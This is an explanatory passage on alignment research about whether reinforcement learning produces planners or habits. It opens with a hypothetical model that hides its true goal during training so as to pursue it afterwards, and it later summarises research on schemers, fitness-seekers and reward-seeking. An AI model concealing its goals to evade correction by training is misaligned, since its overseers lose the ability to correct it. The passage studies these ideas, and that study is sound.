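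Hiding a goal is the only route in which caring about the future makes the model earn more reward today. A stamp-collecting model that wants blue stamps and thinks only of today passes up other colours, so it earns less. If it wanted blue stamps indefinitely and knew that training could change its goals, it might collect every colour for now and pursue blue ones after training. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this might be easier to produce through training than a model that values all stamps, because the preference for blue could stay as it is. The argument requires a model that understands its own training and a gradual path to the long-term goal on which each small change increases reward. The post offers no experiment showing that such a path exists.

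In the post's comments, one reader ranked simplicity as the most likely route, followed by meta-learning and forecasts, with trade last. Krueger and colleagues showed the effect of outer loops experimentally, and experiments with the loan variant of MONA showed that outcome-based approval can reward multi-step plans. The post supports the simplicity route only with a general argument about what neural networks tend to learn.

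### Planners or habits

These routes assume that a trained model has goals. Researchers disagree about whether REINFORCE tends to produce a model that plans to get reward or only a collection of habits that earned reward in the past.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) takes the second view, for policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. It calls an agent a reward optimiser if the agent reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The update rule is no special reason to expect such an agent. The reward is a number that multiplies the score after the action, and the policy need not observe or represent it. If a model is rewarded for collecting stamps and gets them by bidding at auctions, training makes bidding more likely whether the model bids out of habit or because it wants the reward.

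Two readers of *Non-myopia stories* disagreed about what kind of model the daily reward would produce. The first expected a model that repeats whatever used to bring in stamps. The second replied that a planner would outperform such a model because it can foresee that an old habit will stop working, while a habit-based model must lose reward before training corrects it. The first answered that planning wins only if the planner's picture of the world is accurate enough, nothing exploits its errors, and no simpler set of habits does better with the same computing power. The second thought these conditions were either easy to meet or no less of a problem for habits.

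A trained policy can be much more sophisticated than the rule that trained it, so the simplicity of REINFORCE's update doesn't settle this question. The learning-aware players described earlier were recurrent networks trained with a policy gradient, and they adapted to their opponents between updates to their own parameters. This adaptation goes beyond fixed habits, but it isn't the same as wanting reward.

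One run of the loan experiment gives some evidence that habits matter. Farquhar and colleagues had accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, so ordinary training rewarded the model for openly mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still didn't mention nationality. They suspect that it had rarely done so before training, which left almost nothing for the reward to strengthen. A model that searched for ways to earn reward might have found the bonus, but this one may have had no way to find it.

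The ordinary learner's trivial tests are harder to interpret. The model may have planned them to make the next step easy, but the update alone can also explain them, since it credited the tests with the reward for the solution whether or not the model foresaw that reward. Telling the model that trivial tests no longer lead to reward could help distinguish the two explanations. A model that was planning for reward could stop writing them immediately, whereas a habit would persist until further training weakened it. Psychologists use similar experiments to tell planning from habit in animals.

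More recent work suggests that training alone may not distinguish models driven by habit from models that seek reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that models with either motivation, or with almost any long-term goal, could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts such models into three groups. Fitness-seekers want the things that lead training to preserve their behaviour, such as reward. Schemers want something they can achieve only if their behaviour survives training. The rest have a mix of other motivations that together produce equally successful behaviour.

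Even a model that wants reward may have a different time horizon from its training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which is explicitly speculative, distinguishes models that want high reward for the current episode from models that want each individual action to receive as much reinforcement as possible. Both aims can lead to the same actions under whole-episode REINFORCE with one final reward, since every action gets the same multiplier. The aims would lead to different actions if the designer switched to a one-step window and offered the model a small reward now for giving up a larger one later in the episode.
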